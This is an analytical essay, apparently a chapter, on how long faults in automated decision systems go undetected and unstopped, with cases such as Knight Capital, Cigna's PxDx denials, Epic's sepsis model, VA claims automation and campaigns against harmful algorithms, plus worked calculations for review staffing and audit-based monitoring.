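Technicians then searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped at about 10:15, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of some shares than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of the failure. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases.

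Staff noticed a problem almost at once, so most of the damage came from the delay in stopping the router. They tried to diagnose the fault before disconnecting it, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Even a sensible-looking repair was dangerous at that speed, because there was no time to test it.

Knight's failure is only partly comparable to decisions about people, because its errors appeared on its own books within minutes and it had every reason to stop them. An agency that wrongly refuses benefits sees its spending fall, which may look like success. Stock exchanges can also halt trading when a price moves too sharply, but a wrong refusal does not move any price. Knight's failure shows how much a fast system can do before people stop it, but is little help in estimating how long a fault in benefits or lending would go unnoticed. The unread emails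 are the closest parallel, since the VA also had a written report of its defect and did not act on it.

### How much ten reviewers can check

Having people check the decisions is the obvious protection, but it takes a lot of labour. The benefits system from the first section makes 5,000 decisions a day. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing a day's decisions takes 1,250 hours, or 179 reviewers each working seven productive hours.

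An agency that employs ten has 70 hours a day to distribute. The system decides against 500 people a day, 100 of them wrongly, which gives these options:

| What people review | Cases a day | Time per case | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, carefully | 5,000 | 15 minutes | 179 |
| Every refusal or cut, carefully | 500 | 15 minutes | 18 |
| Every refusal or cut, with ten staff | 500 | about 8 minutes | 10 |
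| A random sample, carefully | 280 | 15 minutes | 10 |
| Every decision, with ten staff | 5,000 | about 50 seconds | 10 |

The random sample protects very few people, even if careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. Its 280 cases contain five or six wrong decisions, and the other 94 or so take effect. A 50-second look at every case would protect more people if it caught just 6% of the errors. But the sample is better for finding a shared fault, because examining one wrong decision in detail may reveal the defect that caused the others.

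Reviewing only the 500 decisions a day that go against people takes much less staff time than reviewing every decision, and in this example it still covers all the harmful errors. Even then, ten staff who spend 15 minutes on each case fall behind by 220 cases a day, which leaves 13,200 people in the queue after 60 days. Managers can hire more staff, let people wait or ask for faster reviews, and only faster reviews seem to add neither expense nor delay.

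Social media companies saved time by moderating posts automatically, then had to build slow appeals processes for users who contested the mistakes. Susser calls this kind of effect "displacement." If an agency counts only the time its software saves, it leaves out the time later spent on review.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents cited by the two outlets, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. At that rate, the reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with 75,000 hours if each had taken 15 minutes.

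Cigna's PxDx system compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list, the software marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs the refusal. Former employees told reporters that doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

Speed also changed which claims Cigna refused. A normal medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small bills had been cheaper than questioning them. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna had not been reviewing these claims carefully, so in this case quick refusal replaced payment rather than careful review.

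Cigna calls the report a gross mischaracterisation. According to the company, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, checks bills only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code or appeal. Cigna says that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, that its medical directors do review mismatched claims, and that savings go to its clients. It also says the process uses simple code-matching, without algorithms or artificial intelligence.

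Some of this reply is compatible with the allegations, because an insurer can pay 94% of claims instantly and still give the other 6% hardly any attention. If the 94% applied to the two months that ProPublica described, 300,000 refusals would imply about 5 million claims. The two sides disagree about whether a doctor's review involved any judgement. Neither the 94% nor the 300,000 shows how many refusals were wrong. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

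The courts have not settled the dispute. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports on a ruling in a proposed class action. The judge found that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because they had not rebutted Cigna's evidence that the system did not handle their refusals. But he let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue. The insurance plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege a breach adequately, not prove it.

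The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Why reviewers approve wrong decisions

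More time does not guarantee a better review, because reviewers may still show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, either by following bad advice or by overlooking a problem that the computer did not flag. Even a diligent reviewer can develop this bias. If a system is right 98% of the time, the reviewer sees 49 correct decisions for every wrong one and learns that checking rarely changes anything.

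In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from a chatbot. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others about 85%. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

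*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with software. The software improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgement because of its wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Both experiments were small, and neither involved a reviewer with hundreds of files to clear.

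In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded more broadly that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Worse, he argued, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and shifts the blame to frontline workers who fail to catch the faults. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice, provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and give the public a chance to scrutinise both.

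Reviewers can still be worth having, as Michigan's investigators may have been. Green's argument is strongest against agencies that assume review works because the procedure requires it. An agency can test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many of those errors they catch. That count helps estimate c, the share of errors caught in time, in the accounting formula for H.

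### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

If people can review only a few cases well, an agency might give them only the cases that are difficult for the software. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. An organ procurement organisation normally offers each kidney to compatible patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while the organisation waits for someone to accept it. The organisation can depart from this order to place a kidney faster, but it then passes over patients who were next in line.

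The system has to choose between keeping a kidney in the sequence and considering it for faster placement. Let p be the chance that a patient accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence has a cost of 1, and taking an easy one out has a cost of β. The average costs are:

**Cost of staying in sequence = 1 − p**

**Cost of leaving the sequence = βp**

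The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, so the system keeps a kidney in the sequence if p is at least two-thirds. Because p is an estimate, the system calculates a 99% confidence interval and acts only if the whole interval is on one side of two-thirds.

Two models made these estimates with readable rules, such as limits on the donor's creatinine, a measure of kidney function. If only one model was confident, the system used its estimate. If neither was confident or their estimates conflicted, the system deferred the case. The researchers trained and adjusted the models on past records, then tested them on 21,574 other kidneys from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025.

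| The two models' verdicts | Share of kidneys | Decisions that matched the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both confident, same answer | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only one confident | 14.2% | about 58% (calculated) |
| Neither confident, or opposite answers | 6.5% | 70.4%, by a substitute model |

The system therefore settled 93.5% of cases itself. At the same rate, the benefits agency would have to review 325 cases a day, which would take 12 careful reviewers instead of 179. But a more complex model, not a person, reviewed the deferred kidneys in the study, so the results do not show how well people would have handled the hardest cases.

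Most of the mistakes were also in cases that the system did not defer to reviewers. The percentages imply that about 4,270 decisions did not match the outcome, and only about 410 of those were in deferred cases. Perfect reviewers would therefore have corrected less than a tenth of the mistakes. The system did not defer cases where only one model was confident, although its decisions were least accurate there.

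This happens partly because the confidence interval describes similar kidneys as a group, not each one. Suppose the records show very precisely that patients accept 75% of a certain type of kidney within 100 offers. The system then keeps such kidneys in the sequence with high confidence, yet one in four will prove hard to place. Those are unlucky outcomes of a reasonable rule, and a reviewer with the same information might do no better. But a benefits agency using a similar rule would mislead claimants if it told them it had referred all the doubtful cases to a person.

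Deferral is also poor at catching a shared fault. Michigan's software treated every unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud and did not estimate uncertainty, so it would never have deferred such a case. A trained model can also assign high confidence to a pattern it learned from bad decisions.

Pollack and colleagues deal with this by reviewing the rules as well as the cases. The models' confident decisions came from 113 rules, few enough for experts to read. In a trial run, an AI agent compared the rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for interpretation and considering the opposite action for eight. Some of the eight steered kidneys with high creatinine out of the sequence, although recent studies suggest these kidneys can do well. Reviewing the rules is a better use of experts' limited time than reading thousands of files, but doctors have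 not yet checked the agent's conclusions.

In the test, the system flagged 70% of the better-quality kidneys that had gone unused. The researchers estimate that about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023 could have been candidates for faster placement. Flagged kidneys would still need a recipient, however, and the system does not choose one. It would also have taken 17% of the easily placed kidneys out of the sequence, passing over patients who were next in line. The study used historical records, so it cannot show how many more transplants would have taken place.

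### What waiting costs

Slow decisions also do harm, as the kidney study illustrates. An organ can become unusable while people deliberate, and a family can fall behind on rent while an office checks a valid claim. Susser makes the same point about criminal trials, where the law limits how long a defendant must wait even though more time might produce a more accurate verdict.

The VA reported that its backlog of disability claims, meaning those that have waited more than 125 days, fell by more than a third during 2025. That is good news for veterans if the decisions were right, but the figure does not show whether they were, because a wrong refusal clears a claim from the backlog just as a correct one does. The figure is also self-reported and does not separate the effect of automation from that of staffing, overtime or the number of new claims.

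In the worked example, delaying every decision could do more harm than good. Suppose each of the 4,500 people whose claims the system approves every day loses £10 for each day that payment is late. Holding every case for three days to check it would cost them £135,000. If each of the 100 wrong refusals costs the applicant £1,000, the check would prevent at most £100,000 of losses. Holding only the 500 adverse decisions would leave the 4,500 unaffected and cost the people wrongly refused £30 each.

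An agency can therefore approve claims quickly but take more time before refusing them, as the VA does for bereaved families. Some of the VA's quick approvals still paid too little.

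## Why outcome data reveal faults late

The results of a decision may reveal an error that reviewers missed. A later result, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient recovers, is called an *outcome label*, and an institution that compares enough labels with its decisions should eventually notice a fault. But labels arrive late, and for many people never. The decisions can also change the labels, and an average over everyone can look normal while half the decisions about one small group are wrong.

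### Outcomes that take months

A lender that defines default as three missed monthly payments cannot record any defaults in a loan's first three months. If it judges loans by whether borrowers keep paying for a year, it has to wait a year for the full results of today's decisions. A system that makes 5,000 decisions a day makes 450,000 during a 90-day wait.

The first outcome data can also mislead. A month after a new lending model starts, hardly any of its loans have had time to default, so the model looks excellent if the lender compares these loans with last year's. A fair comparison uses loans of the same age, so the lender has to wait for the new loans to get older.

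*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that older outcomes and the model's current scores cannot, on their own, guarantee anything about today's error rate, so an institution cannot rely on them alone to avoid waiting for new outcomes. Two situations can have identical records so far even if all of today's automated decisions are right in one and wrong in the other, because the labels have not arrived yet. Any rule for trusting the software gives the same answer in both, so it must fail in one of them. To rule out the bad case, an institution has to assume some limit on how fast its error rate can change.

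### People whose outcomes nobody sees

When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to describe data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender, which approves 6,000. Of these, 5,700 repay, so the lender knows of 300 mistakes. It never learns whether the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid. Its records would be the same whether it made 300 wrong decisions (3%), because all of them would have defaulted, or 4,300 (43%), because all of them would have repaid. A fault that makes the lender's model refuse good applicants therefore doesn't appear as an error in the repayment data. It may even improve the figures, because a lender that approves fewer people usually has fewer defaults.

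Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called *contraction*, which uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers. Suppose one loan officer approves 80% of applicants and another approves 60%. An analyst takes the lenient officer's borrowers, uses the model to remove the riskiest until only 60% of the original applicants remain, and compares the remaining borrowers' default rate with that of the strict officer's borrowers. This works only if both officers see similar applicants, and it gives no information about people whom even the lenient officer refuses.

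Statistical adjustment needs assumptions too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who know things that the records leave out, as a judge does after seeing a defendant in court. The data then generally give only a range for a model's performance. To get a single figure, the analyst must assume that among people with the same recorded details, approval is unrelated to the outcome, and that every type of applicant has some chance of approval. A fixed rule that refuses everyone below a cut-off breaks the second assumption by design, which makes consistent software harder to evaluate in this respect than clerks whose decisions vary.

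Medical researchers have long studied the same problem under the name *verification bias*. Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, depending on the patient's characteristics, their own judgement and the resources available. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites earlier studies which found that uneven testing can bias both the labels used to train a model and the estimates of its performance. If a hospital rarely tests a certain kind of patient, its records will show few missed diagnoses among those patients, even if there were many.

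### Decisions that change the evidence

Even a complete set of labels can mislead if the decisions influenced them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose a lender charges extra interest to a group it considers risky, and the higher payments cause some of the defaults. If the lender predicts a default rate of p, the actual rate is 10% + 0.5p. It first predicts 40% and observes 30%. It retrains the model, predicts 30% and observes 25%. With further retraining, the predicted and observed rates both approach 20%. The lender now has an accurate model and no reason to doubt it, although only 10% of the group would have defaulted without the extra interest.

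The general theory describes such a resting point as follows. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model θ. The model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces:

**θ minimises Risk(θ′, D(θ)) over all models θ′**

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model's use would produce:

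**θ minimises Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) over all models θ′**

An institution can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it has and seeing whether anything improves, but it usually cannot check whether the model is optimal, because it has no data on what would happen under models it has never used. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the data at a stable point do not refute the model, and compares such points to echo chambers. Repeated retraining leads to a stable point if people's outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably well behaved. So retraining, the usual remedy when a model's data change, can settle on a harmful policy without anyone noticing.

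Conversely, a useful prediction can look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the outcome. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) gives the example of patient monitoring in intensive care, where predictions are meant to help prevent what they predict. Suppose a system raises an alarm for 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alarms and prevent 40 of those deteriorations. The records then show only 20 deteriorations after 100 alarms, which makes most of the alarms look false. A model trained on those records may learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

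#### Patrols that find crime where they look

In policing, the decision about where to send officers also determines where they find evidence of crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The officer chooses the area by drawing a ball from an urn, which holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and then puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime during the visit, the officer adds another ball of that colour, which makes the next visit to the same area more likely.

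If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of the officer's visits depends on the initial balls and on chance, not on crime. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends all their time in B. The data then contain no new crimes from A, so they cannot show that staying away is a mistake.

Residents' reports help because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. When reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives A about 46% of the visits, close to the 48% that its share of crime would justify. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, A's share falls to about 38%. These figures generously assume that reports and discoveries both reflect the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues show that adjusting the system's inputs can prevent the runaway effect.

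This is a mathematical model with two areas and one officer, so it does not measure what any police force has done. But the mechanism applies to other searches. If a benefits agency looks for fraud only among the claimants its software selects, it will find fraud only among them, and each discovery will seem to justify the selection.

### Small groups inside a normal average

Suppose a system usually gets 5% of decisions wrong, and a fault raises the error rate to 50% for a group that makes up 1% of applicants. The overall error rate rises only to 5.45%, which managers looking at a monthly chart would probably take for ordinary variation.

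An average also gives small and large mistakes equal weight. When Deng tested automatic approval on European card payments, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved transactions. A bank that counted only transactions would have underestimated its exposure to loss.

Reporting error rates by group solves part of the problem, but only if the groups are the right ones. An agency that reports results by age and sex would miss a fault that affects people with two surnames or people who changed jobs mid-month. Checking every conceivable group creates false alarms. If each of 100 groups has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will appear to show a fault when nothing is wrong.

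### How long it takes to detect a fault

An agency can estimate its detection lag in advance. Suppose its system makes 5,000 decisions a day and normally gets 5% wrong, until a fault raises the rate to 8%. The agency audits a random sample of cases. It accepts a 5% chance of raising the alarm when nothing has changed and wants a 90% chance of noticing the fault. If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the faulty one, the number of labelled cases it needs is roughly:

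**n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²**

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. For 5% and 8%, n is about 554. The fault causes 150 extra wrong decisions a day, which gives these results:

| Audits a day | Wait for each outcome | Days to detect | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 28 | 4,200 |
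| 20 | 30 days | 58 | 8,700 |
| 20 | 90 days | 118 | 17,700 |
| 100 | 90 days | 96 | 14,400 |

With a 90-day wait, 13,500 people receive an extra wrong decision before the first label arrives. Five times as many auditors would save only 22 days. Establishing the right answer faster helps far more, but this is possible only for some decisions. An auditor with the full file can often tell immediately whether a benefit refusal was lawful, while a lender has to wait to find out whether a loan is repaid.

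Rare faults take longer to detect. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n audits is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 audits. At 20 audits a day, that takes 150 days, or 240 including the wait for outcomes. By then the fault has affected about 1,200 people. Auditors may also see the fault without recognising it. At the usual 5% error rate, the same 3,000 audits would turn up about 150 ordinary mistakes, and somebody would have to notice that one mistake among them had a different cause.

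The fault in the small group raises the overall error rate only from 5% to 5.45%, so detecting it from that rate would take about 20,800 audits, or nearly three years at 20 a day. If the agency sampled that group separately, seven audits would be enough, because two or more errors in seven cases would be unusual at a 5% error rate but very likely at 50%.

#### Cumulative-sum monitoring

The calculation above assumes that the agency waits for a full batch of audits before it checks the results. A *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) monitor instead updates a running score after every audit. In one version for this example, each wrong decision adds 15 points and each right one subtracts one point, but the score never goes below zero. At a 5% error rate, 100 audits add 75 points and subtract 95, so the score tends to stay low. At 8%, they add 120 and subtract 92, so it climbs. The monitor raises an alarm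 when the score reaches a set threshold.

A higher threshold makes it less likely that a few chance errors close together will set off the alarm, but it also lets a real fault run longer before the score reaches it. By a standard approximation, a monitor with a threshold of 100 points and 20 audits a day raises a false alarm about every five months and detects the rise to 8% in about two weeks. Raising the threshold to 200 reduces false alarms to about one every eight years, but detection then takes about a month, which allows roughly 2,500 more wrong decisions. However, staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore the monitor.

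Neither threshold shortens the 90-day wait. A CUSUM monitor also needs a trustworthy normal rate for comparison. If an agency takes that rate from the system's first months, it will count the effects of a fault present at launch, like the one in Michigan's MiDAS, as normal.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have faced several of these problems at once when predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

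*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Those figures imply that only about one in eight patients flagged had sepsis.

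Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement was about which patients counted as having sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to define sepsis. A company and a hospital can therefore disagree about whether a model works for the same patients. The Michigan data ended in October 2019, and the paper came out 20 months later.

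These results are for the first version of Epic's model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the first version. Yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

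The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory across the four health systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients, and an average across the four systems would not have revealed those additional misses. The researchers found no sign that the model performed disproportionately worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

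Some patients are missing from the accuracy figures. The model is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis did not count as cases.

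An alert can also prompt those same orders, creating the label that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models. This suggests that the switch did not affect the labels, but the old model also raised alerts, which could have influenced the earlier labels in the same way. They would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

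Results also depend on the unit of analysis. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, rather than judging each patient's whole visit, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and sepsis followed in that time for only about 2% of the scores above the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises earlier studies for lacking a comprehensive approach, and reports that AUCs for the first version had ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital monitoring such a model should choose how to define sepsis, which patients to include and what time window to use before looking at the results.

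### A disputed error count at the VA

Finding more errors does not establish what caused them. In December 2021, the VA introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers medical records for disability claims, searches them for key details and writes a summary. If the evidence seems insufficient, the tool orders a medical examination. A staff member then decides the claim, using the summary as a reference.

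*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that the VA recorded more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%. The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It says reviewers found more mistakes because the number of refusals going to these reviews quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

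That could account for most of the increase. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, which leaves about 65,000 errors unexplained, though the periods do not match exactly and one review can find several errors. The rise in appeals alone does not explain why reviewers sent back a larger share, and the VA did not respond to detailed questions about that figure.

But the rising share does not prove that the tool is to blame either. The published figures do not separate human errors from automated ones, and the VA counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, and many do not. If veterans with stronger cases became more likely to appeal, the share would rise even if the quality of decisions stayed the same. A 2022 law on toxic exposures also added to the VA's workload and complicated decisions about when payments should start, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the US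 Government Accountability Office.

Employees at three offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found significant discrepancies between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. This evidence shows that the tool can fail, but not how often, or whether staff working without it would have missed less.

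The VA also points to an accuracy rate of nearly 94%, its best in two years. The rate comes from a sample of both approvals and refusals, with each medical condition scored separately. Errors among refusals could still be rising, because correct approvals can keep the average high.

The VA could narrow the dispute with data it probably holds. It introduced the tool over several years, at different offices and for different conditions, so it could compare the change in error rates after each introduction with the change over the same period where the tool was not yet in use. It would need to check a random sample of all claims, not just appealed ones. The answer matters soon because the VA plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

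### Random audits and what they cost

An institution can fill in missing outcomes by choosing some cases at random and finding out the right answer, whatever the software decided. The choice has to be random because staff who pick suspicious-looking cases, or wait for complaints, get another selective sample.

The lender with 4,000 refusals could test them by approving a few of those applicants anyway. Suppose it picks 40 at random and 20 repay. It can then estimate that about half of all the refusals were wrong, which puts its overall error rate at 23%, with a margin of roughly 17% to 29%. Before the test, it knew only that the rate lay between 3% and 43%. The test results in 20 defaults, and the lender has to wait for them to happen. Such an experiment is much harder to justify when a wrong approval could injure someone. For a benefit refusal, a careful review of the file may be enough,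 preferably by someone who has not seen the software's result.

Deng works out how a fraud department could use random audits to decide when to trust its software. The software approves low-risk payments, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to analysts. Each payment also has a fixed chance of an audit. The department lets the software act alone on a range of scores only if:

**U + La ≤ α**

The department calculates U + La, where U is the highest error rate that is plausible given the audits, L is the fastest daily rise in the error rate that it thinks possible, and a is the average age of the audit results in days. The sum grows as the results age, so old evidence counts for less. If the sum exceeds α, the highest error rate the department will accept, people keep making the decisions.

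In one example with online payments, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds among the payments that the software would approve. With L set to zero, the upper estimate U was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve them. The results were 15 days old on average, so the software would not have had permission under the rule if fraud could have been rising by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. Of the next 3,267 payments, the software approved 2,777 and analysts decided 490. Analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, so they reviewed 798 in total, or 24%. At that rate, the benefits agency with 5,000 decisions a day would need about 44 careful reviewers instead of 179.

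Auditing more cases can reduce analysts' work. For the online payments, auditing 5% of cases left analysts with 27% of the total workload, because there was too little evidence to hand much over to the software. Auditing 10% reduced their share to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%. On the European card payments, analysts had to review 46% of cases on average, but all of them in the busiest twentieth of the periods tested.

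Delay weakens the evidence, while the cost of the audits stays the same. When 10% of the card payments were audited, the evidence was good enough to authorise automation 25% of the time if results arrived immediately, but only 3% of the time if they took seven hours. Deng simulated both the audits and the delays using historical data, so real analysts might be slower or make mistakes. The guarantee also depends on L, which the department has to choose but cannot verify.

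More audits do not reveal a loan's outcome sooner. If outcomes take 90 days to appear, an institution can limit the harm from an unknown fault during that time by capping the number of new cases or by finding signs of trouble that come before the outcomes do.

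## Why complaints are slow to stop a faulty system

People can complain about a faulty system long before outcome data are available. Someone who gets a letter from an automated program demanding money they don't owe may know it is wrong the day it arrives. But the program stops only when an official with the power to stop it learns of the error, and most complaints never reach such an official.

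### From one complaint to a decision to stop

Suppose a benefits program wrongly cuts a woman's payment. If nobody tells her that software made the decision, she will probably blame a clerk or herself. If the notice gives no reason beyond a change in her circumstances, she has nothing specific to dispute. An appeal takes effort, so she may accept the cut.

If a claimant appeals and wins, the agency corrects her file and closes it. The reviewer only has to decide whether her payment was right, not whether the same rule is wrong for everyone else. She had the best reason to keep questioning the rule, and winning removes that reason. Even if the reviewer reports the rule, managers may keep it because they have promised savings from it or have no other way to get through the work.

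The early obstacles lengthen the detection lag, and managers who know about the fault but carry on lengthen the stopping lag.

### Forty campaigns against harmful algorithms

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. They started from cases they knew, searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted researchers and campaigners, and looked specifically for cases outside the US and Europe. They chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents for a timeline, and stopped adding them when new ones no longer revealed new themes. The systems include chatbots, facial recognition and formulas for allocating care, and some run on hand-written rules.

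The researchers sorted the events into six phases, which a campaign can repeat or skip:

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that the system exists, or that it does harm | Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before the public knew |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence about it | In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated how a proposed care formula would affect 1,200 patients |
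| Dissemination | Critics publicise the evidence | The Associated Press reported on a tool that Oregon used to screen child welfare cases |
| Dialogue | The owner answers, denies or ignores the criticism | A US eating disorder charity's executive accused a chatbot user of lying, then retracted it |
| Decision | The owner keeps, repairs or abandons the system, or the law forces the issue | Courts in Arkansas and Idaho ruled against formulas that cut home care |
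| Death | Use ends, and the owner deals with past decisions or leaves them alone | UK exam boards withdrew every grade that an algorithm had set |

Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study. That count includes any system that at least one organisation dropped, such as the policing product PredPol, which other cities kept. Most owners who stopped using a system did so by choice, and some acted quickly after press coverage. Oregon halted its child welfare pilot two weeks after the Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Court cases took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, the patients' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

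People who use a product directly, such as a chatbot, can see what it does and complain in public. People may not know that an agency uses software to make decisions about them, and campaigns against such software took longer. Systems that other processes depend on were also harder to remove. When courts ruled against benefits formulas, for example, officials had to train human assessors quickly. Early public notice, access for outside testers and press coverage all seemed to get faulty systems stopped sooner. Most of these factors work against benefits claimants, because the systems used to assess them are little known and central to an agency's work.

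The figure of 24 out of 40 probably makes complaints look more effective than they are, because the researchers needed cases with plenty of public documents. Complaints that fail quietly leave few documents, and faults that nobody noticed are missing altogether. The researchers drew the factors from patterns they saw in the timelines, and a hand-picked sample cannot show whether, say, press coverage caused a system to fall or followed cases that were already going badly. Johnson and colleagues add that public documents may conceal other motives, such as cost, and that they probably missed cases in countries where people do not speak English.

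### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

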